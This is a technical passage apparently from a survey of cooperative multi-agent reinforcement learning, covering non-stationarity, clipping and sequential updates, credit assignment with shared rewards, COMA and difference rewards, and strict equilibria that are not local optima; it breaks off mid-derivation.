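This failure can occur without poor local optima. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nekoei, Badrinaaraayanan et al., 2023) gives an example in which three agents each receive a noisy measurement of the same number. Each agent multiplies its measurement by a factor it chooses, and the team wants the average of the three results to be close to the true number. The only optimum is for each agent to use a factor of 6/7. If all three start at 0 and repeatedly choose their best responses at the same time, they pick 2, then about −0.67, then about 2.89. Each agent tries to correct the team's entire error, so together they overcorrect, and their factors' distance from 6/7 grows by a third each round. If the agents take turns instead, they converge.

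### Information that goes out of date

Long steps do harm even when every estimate is fresh. Old estimates can also make short steps go the wrong way.

Suppose agent 1 learns from a critic that it fitted while $q$ was 0.4. The critic values left at 0.6 and right at 0.4. Once $q$ is 0.8, the true values are 0.2 and 0.8, so the critic ranks the actions wrongly, and agent 1 computes a slope of +0.2 where the true slope is −0.6. If the critic corrects a tenth of its error each time agent 1 tries an action, its ranking is right again after about three tries of each action. If it corrects a hundredth, this takes about 29 tries of each, and agent 1 may keep updating its policy in the wrong direction in the meantime.

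Plain DGD avoids this problem because it uses rewards from the current runs, and an outdated baseline only makes its estimate noisier.

Replayed data cause a related problem. Many deep learning methods store past experience in a replay buffer and reuse it. This often works well with a single agent, because the environment still responds to each action as it did before. In a team, the response changes as teammates learn. In the example, agent 1 would estimate from old records that left earns 0.6 on average. Reweighting the records by the ratio of agent 2's new and old action probabilities would double the weight of those in which agent 2 went left (0.8/0.4) and cut the weight of the others to a third (0.2/0.6). This would give the correct value for left, $0.6 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.2$, but agent 1 doesn't know agent 2's probabilities. The correction can help when such information is available.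 Papoudakis and colleagues report that a correction of this kind significantly improved independent Q-learning on a task in the video game StarCraft.

Amato points out that replay can also make learning noisy and unstable if agents draw from their own buffers separately, because they then learn from different runs. Some early teams of deep Q-learners did better with replay switched off. A simple fix is for the agents to keep buffers of the same size, label each record by episode and time step, and use the same random seeds. They then draw the same runs without exchanging messages, but the runs are as old as before.

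Timing matters for the same reason. Suppose agent 2 updates first and reaches $q = 0.8$, which raises $V$ to 0.56. If agent 1 then applies a gradient estimated before agent 2 moved, the team ends up at $V = 0.32$ again. If agent 1 collects new runs first, it estimates a slope of −0.6 and moves to $p = 0$, which raises $V$ to 0.8. Updating at different times is harmless here as long as the data are fresh. DGD's convergence guarantee still depends on simultaneous learning, though Amato notes that methods may work well in some tasks without it.

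### Remedies and what they ask of the learners

Agents can reduce the damage by changing their policies less, taking turns or learning at different speeds. The table shows each remedy applied to one round of the example, starting from $p = q = 0.4$.

| Update | New $p$, $q$ | $V$ | What the learners must agree on or share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents, step size 2 | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.32 | When to update |
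| Both agents, each change limited to 0.05 | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.495 | A limit suited to the size of the team |
| Agent 1, then agent 2, step size 2 | 0.8, 0 | 0.80 | An order, and either new runs after each turn or the earlier agents' action probabilities |
| Agent 1 with step size 2, agent 2 with 0.2 | 0.8, 0.44 | 0.536 | A schedule of learning rates |

### Limiting how far the team moves

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a policy-gradient method that makes several updates from each batch of data. It uses clipping, which is meant to keep the policy from drifting too far from the one that produced the batch. Once the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one has moved by more than a chosen fraction $\epsilon$ in the direction that the data favour, moving it further no longer improves the training objective. Independent PPO (IPPO) runs PPO separately for each agent.

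The theory behind PPO says that a single agent's value rises if the estimated gain from an update exceeds a penalty for the size of the policy change. Sun, Devlin and colleagues (2023), in *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity*, point out that this theory doesn't cover IPPO, because it assumes that an agent's transitions change only through the agent's own policy. They split the change that agent $k$ experiences into one part from its own update and one from each teammate's. This leads to a bound that depends on the whole team's movement:

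$$J(\tilde\pi_k) - J(\pi_k) \ge \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left\{\sum_{j=1}^{N} U_j - \frac{2N\gamma\xi\alpha}{1-\gamma}\right\}.$$

The left-hand side is the change in agent $k$'s expected return when all $N$ agents update. $U_j$ is the estimated gain from agent $j$'s update. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the policy's average, and $\xi$ is the largest magnitude an advantage can have. The key quantity, $\alpha$, adds up how far every agent's action probabilities have moved. If the team's total movement has to stay within a fixed limit, each agent can safely use only about $1/N$ of that limit, so the clip range should shrink as the team grows.

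The running example supports this advice, since equal moves by the two agents raise $V$ only if each probability changes by less than 0.2. With $N$ agents, there are $N$ individual gains but $N(N-1)/2$ pairs that can interfere with each other. If every pair interacts about equally, the safe step for each agent shrinks roughly as $1/N$.

The bound itself guarantees much less. The gains $U_j$ sum to at most $2\xi\alpha$, so the right-hand side can be positive only if $\gamma < 1/(N+1)$. The discount factor must therefore be below 1/3 for two agents and below 1/11 for ten, but typical values are close to 1. Smaller updates don't help, because the gain and the penalty shrink in proportion. In the single-agent theorem, small updates are safe because the penalty shrinks with the square of the change. Sun and colleagues also assume that the agents' local states together make up the full state, and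 their practical method trains one shared network for all agents.

The experiments are more convincing. Sun and colleagues used the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of battles in which each agent controls one unit. At a fixed clip range of 0.1, the team's total policy change grew almost in proportion to the number of agents. On four maps, a clip range of 0.1 consistently gave better returns than larger ranges. At 0.5 and 1.0, learning soon levelled off, especially on maps with 10 and 27 agents. A range of 0.01 was too small for teams of five and eight.

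Clipping limits the ratios only loosely, though. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ some ratios still exceeded 1.2, and with $\epsilon = 0.3$ some reached 1.6. Clipping the joint action's ratio worked better than clipping each agent's ratio separately, but an agent would need its teammates' probabilities to compute the joint ratio. Separate clip ranges need much less coordination, because the agents only have to know roughly how many of them there are and choose a range before training starts.

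### Updating one agent at a time

*Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that even cooperative agents can have conflicting update directions. It introduces two algorithms, HATRPO and HAPPO, which update the agents in sequence. Zhong and colleagues later extended the theory.

Its central lemma splits the advantage of a joint action into one term per agent. For two agents,

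$$A(s, a_1, a_2) = A_1(s, a_1) + A_2(s, a_1, a_2),$$

where $A_1$ averages over agent 2's action and $A_2$ is what agent 2's action adds once $a_1$ is known. In the running example, agent 1's move to the left has an advantage of $0.6 - 0.48 = 0.12$. If agent 2 then goes right, it adds $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$. If it also goes left, it adds $0 - 0.6 = -0.6$. Agent 2 can therefore see the collision coming, which it could not do when both agents updated at once.

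In each round, the idealised algorithm draws a random order for the agents. Each agent in turn maximises its own term, given the new policies of the agents before it, minus a penalty for changing its policy. An agent can always score zero by changing nothing, so the total can't be negative. Zhong and colleagues prove that the team's value never falls from one round to the next and that, if every order has a chance of being drawn, any policies the process settles towards are Nash equilibria, though these can still be far from the team's best policy.

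The agents don't need new runs between turns, because agent 2 reweights the existing batch by the ratio of agent 1's new action probabilities to its old ones. An isolated agent couldn't make this correction to its replayed data. In the example, the weights are again 2 and 1/3, and agent 2 uses them to estimate that left is now worth 0.2 and right 0.8. But this requires agent 1 to share its probabilities. The algorithms also use a joint advantage estimate from central training, so they do not fit the setting of DGD.

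The proofs assume that every agent sees the full state, and HATRPO and HAPPO only approximate the algorithm in the theorem. *Order Matters* (2023) adds that reusing one batch for the whole sequence of updates loses the guarantee that each single agent's update is an improvement, though a guarantee for the joint policy can still hold. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the extra computation need not be a concern, but Matsunaga and colleagues object that training time grows with the number of agents. They left HATRPO out of one StarCraft comparison because they estimated that training would take up to 40 days.

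Fully separate agents could take turns learning without sharing probabilities if each collected fresh runs during its own turn. Nekoei and colleagues prove that this converges to a Nash equilibrium when each agent finds an exact best response. The agents still have to know whose turn it is, and only one of them learns at a time.

### Learning at different speeds

Nekoei and colleagues propose a compromise in which one agent learns quickly while the others learn slowly, and the fast role passes to the next agent after a set number of training steps. Equal speeds give ordinary independent learning, and a slow rate of zero gives strict turn-taking. In the running example, the interaction term is $-2\,\Delta p\,\Delta q$, so it is small whenever either change is small. $V$ reaches 0.536 after the round in the table and 0.68 after a second round with the same rates.

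Nekoei and colleagues tested the idea on 12 cooperative tasks, including StarCraft battles and a simulated warehouse. On a scale from 0 to 1, IPPO's mean score rose from 0.534 to 0.599 and that of independent Q-learning rose from 0.363 to 0.404. Some of this gain may come from extra tuning, because the two-speed versions have two learning rates and a switching period to adjust, while the originals have only one learning rate. When the two Q-learning versions each had 50 tuning trials, the two-speed version was better on 7 of 10 tasks, so tuning is unlikely to explain the whole gain, but the advantage was less consistent. The method has no convergence proof for gradient learning.

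The agents exchange no data under this scheme, so it is much closer to DGD than HAPPO is. They must still agree in advance on the learning rates and on when to switch, and each must count the training steps.

### Recent guarantees

Several newer methods get their guarantees by adding coordination. *Multi-Agent Guided Policy Optimization* (2025) trains a central policy that picks the agents' actions one after another, and separate learners then imitate it. It guarantees steady improvement when policies are small enough to store as tables. *SeeUPO* (2026) studies sequential updates in a special case where agents act in a fixed order and their actions cause no state transitions. In that case, updating the agents in reverse order reaches the global optimum, because each agent can adapt to later agents that have already learned.

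Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL*, come closer to independent learning. Each agent in their network trains its own policy and critic using information from agents up to $k$ links away. They prove that a finite number of samples is enough to bring the team close to a point where the gradient is small. The error bound accounts for the outdated critics described above, with a term for how well the critics keep up with the changing policies. Another term covers the influence of agents more than $k$ links away, and it shrinks rapidly as $k$ grows if influence fades with distance.

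A policy can have a small gradient and still be poor, and Zhang and colleagues prove that learners of this kind are not, in general, guaranteed to reach the global optimum. Adding a strong enough bonus for random behaviour can restore global convergence, but the team then reaches the optimum of the reward plus the bonus, which may not be the policy that earns the most reward.

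## How much can an agent learn about its own actions from a shared reward?

An agent's updates can be unreliable even when its teammates keep their policies fixed. The teammates still choose their actions at random, and the shared reward combines the effects of their actions with the effect of the agent's own. Working out the agent's contribution is the problem of credit assignment. Credit must also be assigned across time, since a reward may depend on actions from many steps earlier, and longer tasks make the gradient noisier. But dividing credit among agents is hard even in a task that lasts one step.

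When the agents share one reward and use fresh data, DGD's gradient estimate is unbiased but noisy. Collecting more episodes reduces the noise. It would not correct a biased estimate, because the average would converge to the wrong value. A small example shows how the noise grows with the size of the team.

### An adding game

Each of $N$ agents chooses 0 or 1, once, and the team's reward $R$ is the sum of the choices. Everyone should choose 1. Agent $i$'s controller has one parameter, the log-odds of choosing 1, and at the start both choices have probability one half. The score is then $x_i = a_i - \tfrac12$, which is either $+\tfrac12$ or $-\tfrac12$. With the average reward $N/2$ as the baseline, the agent's estimate from one episode is

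$$\hat g_i = \left(R - \tfrac{N}{2}\right) x_i = x_i \sum_{j} x_j = \tfrac14 + x_i \sum_{j \neq i} x_j.$$

The first term, 1/4, is the correct gradient. The second term comes from the teammates and has mean zero, but each of its $N-1$ products is $+\tfrac14$ or $-\tfrac14$ at random and adds 1/16 to the variance. The estimate therefore has mean 1/4 and variance $(N-1)/16$.

Suppose the agent wants the standard error to be a tenth of the mean, or 1/40. Averaging $M$ episodes divides the variance by $M$, so it needs

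$$\sqrt{\frac{N-1}{16M}} = \frac{1}{40}, \qquad M = 100\,(N-1).$$

That is 100 episodes for two agents and 9,900 for a hundred. These are totals for the team, since all the agents can learn from the same episodes. Without the baseline, a team of a hundred would need 1,009,900 episodes.

As an example of this noise, suppose 60 out of 100 agents happen to choose 1, making the reward 10 above the baseline. Every agent that chose 1 gets an estimate of +5, twenty times the true gradient, and every agent that chose 0 gets −5 and moves further towards choosing 0. In a team of this size, a single episode moves a given agent the right way 50% of the time, the wrong way 42% of the time, and not at all 8% of the time. In a team of two, an episode never moves either agent the wrong way.

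The team's joint update is more reliable than any single agent's. In the example, 60 agents move up and 40 move down by the same amount, so the joint step still goes uphill. In this game it can never go downhill, because its component along the true gradient is proportional to $(R - N/2)^2$. But most of the step is error that later episodes have to cancel out. DGD doesn't need to average 9,900 episodes before each update. It can take many small steps and let the errors cancel, but this requires a small learning rate, and a larger team needs a smaller one.

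*Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Kuba, Wen and colleagues, 2021) proves a general result of the same form. A critic that takes everyone's actions as input produces more variance than one that takes only the agent's own, and the extra variance grows at most linearly with the number of agents. It also grows with the square of how much each teammate's action matters. In the adding game, a teammate whose choice was worth 3 points instead of 1 would contribute nine times as much variance.

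Their comparison assumes that both critics are exact, which favours the independent learner. An exact critic for agent $i$ alone would give the average reward for each of the agent's two actions, taken over the teammates' choices, so the estimate would be 1/4 every time. But the agent has to learn those two averages from the same noisy rewards, and estimating the difference between them to within a tenth again takes $100(N-1)$ episodes. An agent's own critic therefore can't add information that isn't in the rewards, though it can reuse what it learned from earlier episodes, which may be out of date once the teammates have changed.

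### When everyone has to get it right

The growth is only linear because the adding game is so forgiving: each agent's choice is worth 1 point whatever the others do. Now suppose that the team earns 1 if all the agents choose 1, and 0 otherwise. Under random play a team of ten succeeds once in 1,024 episodes. The same calculation as before, with the average reward as the baseline, gives

$$M = 100\,(2^N - 2),$$

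which is 200 episodes for two agents, 102,200 for ten and about 105 million for twenty. In a strongly coupled task of this kind, an agent gets useful information only in the rare episodes when its teammates happen to do the right thing.

*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu et al., 2017) contains a well-known proposition that, in such games, the probability of a one-episode gradient estimate pointing in the right direction falls in proportion to $0.5^N$. The proposition fails for the game as printed, which rewards the team whenever all the actions are equal, whether all 0 or all 1. The two ways of succeeding make opposite contributions to the gradient, and these cancel at the starting point, so the true gradient there is zero. The proposition holds for the all-or-nothing game above if the learner uses no baseline.

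Even there, the other episodes don't push the agents the wrong way, because their reward is 0, which makes the gradient estimate 0 and leaves the policies unchanged. The proposition is therefore about how rarely random exploration finds a reward. It doesn't show that large teams nearly always step in the wrong direction, and in the adding game the team's combined step is never in the wrong direction.

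### How much information one number can carry

A more sophisticated algorithm than DGD might learn more from the same rewards, but *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Bagnell and Ng, 2005) sets a limit on how much more. Its hard case is nearly the same as the adding game. Each of $n$ agents has two actions, one with a local reward of 1 and the other with a local reward of 0, and the rewarded action varies between agents. The learner observes only the average of the local rewards.

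The proof counts possibilities. The average can take only $n+1$ values, so after $m$ trials the learner can have seen at most $(n+1)^m$ different sequences of rewards, and it can output at most that many different policies. There are $2^n$ possible patterns of right actions. If $m$ is too small, the policies that the learner might output can't cover enough of the patterns. To come within 0.05 of the best average reward on every such problem, any algorithm needs at least

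$$m \ge \frac{0.32\,n - \ln 4}{\ln(n+1)}$$

trials. Bagnell and Ng illustrate this with a city of 100,000 traffic lights, which they suggest might need on the order of 100,000 days of experience. The formula itself gives a lower figure, about 2,780 days, and only 7 trials for a hundred agents. It is a floor for every possible algorithm, including central ones that use everyone's actions, and DGD is far above it.

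If each agent could observe its own local reward, the hard case would be trivial, because an agent could find the right action by trying each one once. For longer tasks, Bagnell and Ng prove that the number of trials needs to grow only with the logarithm of $n$. Their proof requires that each agent's state directly affects only a limited number of neighbours, that the learner knows who those neighbours are, and that it can explore every local situation often enough. The learner uses the local rewards to build a model of the whole system, then searches that model for the policy with the highest total reward, which can take a lot of computation.

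Bagnell and Ng also ran REINFORCE on a simulated ring of computers, in which a machine is more likely to fail if its neighbour has failed and the agents decide when to reboot. With the global reward, the number of samples needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents. With rewards from each agent's neighbourhood, it stayed about the same as teams grew to more than 100 agents. However, they warn that REINFORCE with local rewards may not converge to the team's optimum.

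### Filtering out the teammates

When local rewards aren't available, an agent could try to reconstruct its own from the global one. Chang, Ho and Kaelbling (2003), in *All learning is local*, model the global reward at time $t$ as

$$g_t = r(s_t) + b_t, \qquad b_{t+1} = b_t + z_t,$$

where $r(s_t)$ is the agent's own reward in its current state, $b_t$ is everything due to the rest of the team, and $z_t$ is a small random change. A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity through noisy measurements, estimates both parts as the agent moves around. The agent then learns from its estimate of $r$. It needs no information from its teammates.

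In one test, ten agents each moved about a 5 by 5 grid without getting in one another's way and received the sum of everyone's rewards. Most of the filtering agents quickly found the best policy, and three settled on slightly worse ones. Ordinary Q-learners started well, and about half of them found the best policy. But when the others caught up, the shared reward rose regardless of what the early learners were doing, which led them to abandon their good policies.

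That failure is partly specific to Q-learning. In DGD, a steady rise in the teammates' rewards would not change the average gradient, and an updated baseline would remove most of the added noise. The filter also handles slow changes better than sudden ones. In the adding game, every teammate makes a new choice in each episode, so the last value of $b$ predicts the next one poorly. And the model assumes that the reward is the sum of the agent's part and the team's part, which rules out strongly coupled tasks.

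### Asking what would have happened otherwise

A difference reward compares the team's reward with what the team would have received if one agent had done something else. For agent $i$ it is

$$D_i = R(s, \mathbf{a}) - R(s, \mathbf{a}_{-i}, c_i),$$

where $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ stands for the teammates' actual actions and $c_i$ is a fixed default action for agent $i$. The idea comes from David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer. In a one-step task, the second term doesn't depend on what agent $i$ chose, so it works as a baseline and introduces no bias. In longer tasks this needs more care, because the agent's earlier actions affect the later states, and the subtracted terms depend on those states.

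In the adding game with a default of 0, the teammates' choices cancel, so $D_i$ equals $a_i$. The variance of the gradient estimate falls to 1/16 for a team of any size. Subtracting 1/2, the average of $a_i$, from $D_i$ makes the estimate exactly 1/4 in every episode.

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) point out in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* that a difference reward usually requires a simulator that can replay the same moment with one agent's action changed, and a separate replay for each agent. Someone also has to choose the default action, and it is often unclear which to choose.

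Their own method, COMA, replaces the replays with a critic. During training, a central critic $Q(s, \mathbf{a})$ learns to predict the return from the full state and everyone's actions. For each agent, COMA then averages the critic's predictions over the actions that the agent might have taken, holding the teammates' actions fixed:

$$A_i(s, \mathbf{a}) = Q(s, \mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid h_i)\, Q(s, \mathbf{a}_{-i}, a_i').$$

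The sum is the counterfactual baseline. It depends on the teammates' actions but not on agent $i$'s own, so subtracting it leaves the average gradient unchanged. It also doesn't require a default action. To limit computation, the network takes the teammates' actions as input and outputs one value for each of agent $i$'s possible actions, instead of one for every joint action.

With an exact critic, COMA also removes all the noise in the adding game. Its critic is easier to learn than an agent's own critic because it receives everyone's actions, and given those actions the reward is no longer random. In a team of a hundred, a central critic designed to add up the agents' separate effects could learn all of those effects from little more than a hundred episodes.

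In the all-or-nothing game, these methods help much less. If agent $i$'s default action is 0, the team would always fail with it, so the difference reward equals the team's reward. COMA gives agent $i$ a signal whenever all its teammates choose 1, even if agent $i$ chose 0, which doubles the number of useful episodes. The table shows how many episodes each method needs for a standard error of a tenth of the mean. The first two rows use the average signal as a baseline.

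| Learning signal | What it requires | Adding game, 100 agents | All-or-nothing game, 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | The reward | 9,900 | 102,200 |
| Difference reward, default 0 | A simulator and a default action | 1 | 102,200 |
| COMA with an exact critic | The state and everyone's actions during training | 1 | 51,100 |

An agent's own random choices also add noise. Suppose that every agent in the adding game has learned to choose 1 with probability 0.9. COMA's estimate is then 0.01 when the agent chooses 1 and 0.81 when it chooses 0, and reaching the same accuracy takes about 710 episodes, whatever the size of the team. Kuba and colleagues make the general point that the counterfactual baseline reduces the noise from teammates but leaves a large variance from the agent's own exploration. They derive the baseline that minimises the variance. In this example, it values the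 agent's own choice at 0.1 instead of COMA's 0.9, and the estimate is 0.09 whichever number the agent chooses. In their experiments, adding such a baseline to COMA and to a multi-agent version of PPO made training more stable and improved the results.

Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, give the opposite of Kuba and colleagues' account, describing COMA as reducing the noise from an agent's own action but not the noise from its teammates. The adding game supports Kuba and colleagues. However, the all-or-nothing game shows that Yang and Liu are right that COMA doesn't always remove teammate noise.

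Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on StarCraft battles in which each unit had a limited field of view. They compared it with a central critic that used an ordinary baseline and with independent actor–critic learners, which shared network weights but had critics that used only local information. The table gives the percentage of battles won at the end of training, averaged over 35 runs. For the independent learners, it gives the better of two versions on each map.

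| Team | Independent learners | Central critic, ordinary baseline | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 56 | 83 | 87 |
| 5 marines | 63 | 71 | 81 |
| 5 wraiths | 57 | 76 | 82 |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 27 | 39 | 47 |

The last two columns isolate the effect of the counterfactual baseline, which added between 4 and 10 points. On three of the four maps the 95% intervals of the two methods overlap, so the baseline probably helped but the central critic mattered more on most maps. All these teams are small. Foerster and colleagues expected larger ones to be difficult, and found that the main obstacle to scaling was getting several agents to explore together, which a better baseline can't do much to solve.

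### Local rewards that mislead

Local rewards avoid most of the noise in a large team, but they can introduce bias. Suppose the agents stand in a ring. An agent that chooses 1 gains 1 point for itself and costs the neighbour on its right 2 points. A router might do something similar by clearing its own queue onto a neighbour that is already congested. Agent $i$'s local reward is

$$r_i = a_i - 2a_{i-1},$$

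and the team's reward, the sum of these, is minus the number of agents that choose 1. Everyone should choose 0. But an agent that learns from $r_i$ alone estimates a gradient of +1/4, when the true one is −1/4. It needs only 400 episodes to reach our standard of accuracy, in a team of any size, and it learns precisely the wrong thing.

Bagnell and Ng's logarithmic result doesn't have this problem, because their learner still maximises the total reward and uses local rewards as data about the system. REINFORCE with local rewards tries to maximise the local rewards themselves.

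The agents in the ring can fix the bias without observing the whole team's reward. Agent $i$ affects only its own reward and that of the neighbour on its right, so it can learn from the sum of the two. The gradient is then correct, and 500 episodes are enough for any number of agents. Learning from the shared reward would take 9,900 episodes with a hundred agents.

### Agreeing with the neighbours

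In the modular robot of Varshavskaya and colleagues, the modules learned to move once they repeatedly averaged their rewards with their neighbours'. The value they converge to depends on how they average. If pairs of modules take turns averaging their two values, the total stays the same and every module ends up with the true mean. But in the experiments, each module averaged with all its neighbours at once, which gives more weight to the rewards of modules with many neighbours.

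If three modules in a row have rewards of 7, 0 and 0, the mean is about 2.33. But if each module repeatedly replaces its value with the average of its own and its neighbours' values, all three converge to 2, because the middle module has a weight of 3/7 and each end module has a weight of 2/7. In one configuration of the 15-module robot, the true mean was 2.4 but the modules converged to 0.63. The modules that had moved furthest were in an arm, where they had few neighbours and so received less weight.

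The agents were therefore optimising a slightly different function from the team's mean reward. Varshavskaya and colleagues expected this to help by discouraging stretched-out shapes in which the robot gets stuck, but in their tests with 15 modules, the robot didn't get stuck less often than when it learned from the true mean. With 20 modules that also pooled their experience, the robot learned a more compact way of moving and earned significantly less reward than it did under central training. It still got stuck about as often, in 6 out of 10 trials compared with 5.

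Agreeing on a reward gives every module the shared reward that DGD assumes, along with all its noise. Pooling experience is what reduces the noise. If all the agents in the adding game share one parameter, the team's estimate is $(R - N/2)^2$, and the number of episodes needed is

$$M = 200\,\frac{N-1}{N},$$

or 198 for a hundred agents instead of 9,900. Each agent still gets a poor estimate, but there are a hundred of them and their errors partly cancel. This works because every agent in that game should do the same thing. It would be no use in Bagnell and Ng's hard case, where the right action differs from agent to agent.

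### Working out who affects whom

In the ring it was obvious which rewards an agent could influence. In a longer task, an agent can also influence rewards indirectly. It changes its neighbour's state, the neighbour acts differently, and a third agent's reward changes some steps later. Syed and Bai (2025), in *Structured Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trace these paths with a Bayesian network, a diagram with an arrow from each quantity to those that depend directly on it. They build the network from three lists: whose states and actions affect each agent's next state, whom each agent observes, and whose states and actions affect each agent's reward. Following the arrows backwards from an agent's reward leads to every agent that could have influenced it.

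Each agent then learns a critic for its own local reward, using information only from the agents on that list. To improve its policy, it adds up the critics of the agents it can influence. Leaving out the other rewards adds no bias, because they don't depend on its actions. Syed and Bai prove that the resulting gradient estimate has lower variance than one based on a critic for the whole team, provided the estimates are unbiased and the smaller critics are at least as accurate as the large one. Their theorem compares estimates without baselines, and a good baseline would remove some of the difference.

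The experiments tested the method on simulated warehouses that pass stock to one another and on heating control for a building with 40 zones. The main comparison was with Lowe and colleagues' MADDPG, in which every agent's critic uses information from the whole team. The rewards are negative, so values nearer zero are better, and each reported reward is an average over 15 runs.

| Task | Structured critics | MADDPG | Best other method |
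|---|---|---|---|
| 9 warehouses | −0.35 | −0.417 | −0.67 |
| 40 warehouses | −13.68 | −18.09 | −14.72 |
| 40 heating zones | −160.86 | −1,311.87 | −356.47 |

The difference for 9 warehouses is small compared with the spread between runs, though the structured method learned faster. In the 40-warehouse task, every agent could eventually influence every other, so the method's advantage there cannot have come from leaving agents out. It probably came from learning a separate critic for each local reward. A shortened version, which followed influence for only two steps, learned faster still and ended with almost the same reward (−13.73). In the heating task, the shortened version lost more reward, finishing at −174.43.

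The method requires local rewards and a correct map of who affects whom, and the agents must exchange information during training. The experiments used controllers that always pick the same action in the same situation, whereas the variance theorem covers controllers that choose at random, so the results are stronger evidence for the decomposition than for the theorem.

### Taking a direction from an engineering model

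Yang and Liu instead use a mathematical model of a good overall state. Many engineered systems have such a model, even if it can't specify what each agent should do. In cloud computing, for instance, a sensible target is for each server's load to be proportional to its capacity. Their method, descent-guided policy gradient, rewards an agent for moving the system towards this kind of target.

Let $x$ be the state of the system, such as the load on every server, and $\tilde x$ the target. Let $z_i$ describe how agent $i$'s action changes $x$. The method replaces the usual advantage $A_i$ with

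$$(1-\alpha)\,A_i - \alpha\,\langle x - \tilde x,\, z_i\rangle,$$

where $\alpha$ is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose two servers with capacities 3 and 1 share a load of 8. The targets are 6 and 2. If the actual loads are 5 and 3, an agent that put a task of size 1 on the small server gets a guidance term of $1 \times (3-2) = 1$, which counts against that choice. Had it used the large server, the term would have been $1 \times (5-6) = -1$, which counts in favour. The agent needs to know about only the server it used, so the noise doesn't build up with the size of the team.

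Yang and Liu measured how variance changes with the number of agents in a one-step game where $N$ agents choose among $N$ resources and share a penalty for congestion. The variance of the ordinary gradient estimate rose from 8.9 with 5 agents to about 5,700 with 1,500, while the variance of the guidance term levelled off at about 2.

The theory assumes that one step changes each part of the system by only a limited amount, however many agents there are; that the target doesn't depend on the agents' policies; and that moving towards the target always improves the team's expected reward. Under the last two assumptions, and with flexible enough policies, Yang and Liu prove that the guidance doesn't change where the gradient is zero. The third assumption matters most. For cloud scheduling, they prove that moving towards the target evens out the load, but they have to assume that a more even load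 improves the actual reward, which also includes delays and energy use. If it doesn't, the guidance is biased in the same way as a bad local reward.

They also prove that the variance can stay bounded as the team grows, but only if $\alpha$ approaches 1, and then the agents mostly follow the model and ignore the reward. The experiments used a fixed $\alpha$ of 0.9 for teams of 100 or more. This gives the ordinary gradient a weight of 0.1 and cuts its variance by a factor of 100, but the remaining variance still grows with the team. At 1,500 agents in the congestion game, it would be about 57, far more than the guidance term contributes.

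In the cloud-scheduling task with 10 agents, the method reached a reward of −9.69, compared with −28.71 for IPPO and −29.40 for MAPPO, a version of PPO with a central critic, even though Yang and Liu trained those two for 2.5 times as many episodes. With two agents, all three methods did about equally well. The similar scores of IPPO and MAPPO suggest that a central critic alone did little to reduce the noise here. With 1,500 agents, IPPO and MAPPO didn't converge, while the guided agents came within 10% of their final reward in fewer than 10 episodes on average. The guided agents scored −10.41, slightly better than a central scheduling rule that used the state of every server (−10.66).

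The guidance gave agents much of the answer in advance, so these comparisons don't show that guided agents are better at extracting information from a shared reward. In Yang and Liu's 50-agent comparison, agents trained with a low weight on the guidance ended slightly ahead of those trained with a high weight, at −8.75 against −9.04, but learned more slowly at first. For the larger teams, Yang and Liu kept the high weight throughout.

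## Why does learning stop at policies that are not the team's best?

The gradient can be zero, or so small that learning practically stops, at joint policies far below the team's best. This can happen even if every agent uses its exact gradient, so collecting more data to reduce the noise in the gradient estimates doesn't help. Short steps with fresh data keep the agents from undoing one another's progress, but they don't help here either.

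Two standard concepts, the local optimum and the Nash equilibrium, describe the policies where learning stops. At a local optimum, no small change to the controllers raises the value, even if all the agents change at once. At a Nash equilibrium, no agent can raise the value by changing only its own controller, however large the change. The best joint policy is both, but Garrido-Merchán shows that a team can also have equilibria worse than its best policy.

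### Are strict equilibria local optima?

A Nash equilibrium is strict if every change by a single agent lowers the value. Peshkin and colleagues claim in their Theorem 2 that every strict Nash equilibrium is a local optimum for gradient learning with separate controllers. They argue that raising or lowering any one agent's parameters lowers the value, so every partial derivative must be zero. They then conclude that the value falls in every direction, which would make the point a local maximum.

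That last step is wrong, because the definition of an equilibrium covers only the directions in which one agent moves. Suppose each agent has one parameter and the value is

$$V(x,y) = -x^2 - y^2 + 3xy.$$

If only agent 1 moves from zero, the value is $-x^2$, and if only agent 2 moves, it is $-y^2$. Zero is therefore a strict equilibrium. But if both agents move to 0.1, the value rises to 0.01. Zero is a saddle point, which is a maximum in some directions and a minimum in others.

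A simple team task has this value function. Two agents observe nothing and each choose $a$ or $b$ at each of two steps. The team earns 1.5 at every step where they match, plus 1 for each agent whose second action differs from its first. With memoryless controllers, agent 1 picks $a$ with probability $\tfrac12 + x$ at both steps and agent 2 picks it with probability $\tfrac12 + y$. The expected total is then

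$$2.5 + 2\,(-x^2 - y^2 + 3xy).$$

Choosing at random is a strict equilibrium worth 2.5, but the agents would earn 3 if both always picked $a$. (With enough memory to tell the steps apart, they could switch from $a$ to $b$ together and earn 5.)

This flaw in the theorem helps learners, because the agents can leave such an equilibrium by following the gradient. Any slight shared lean towards $a$ grows with each small step, and any difference between the agents shrinks. *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry, 2018) proves that gradient learners almost surely avoid equilibria of this kind if they start at random or have noisy but unbiased gradients. The result includes games in which all the agents maximise the same function.

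The theorem's claim does hold for strict equilibria in a one-shot game where each agent has a separate probability for every action. The value is then linear in each agent's own probabilities. An agent that mixes two actions could shift between them without loss, so a strict equilibrium has to be deterministic. Suppose there are two actions each and the agents depart from such an equilibrium with small probabilities $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$. The value changes by

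$$-c_1\epsilon_1 - c_2\epsilon_2 + k\,\epsilon_1\epsilon_2,$$

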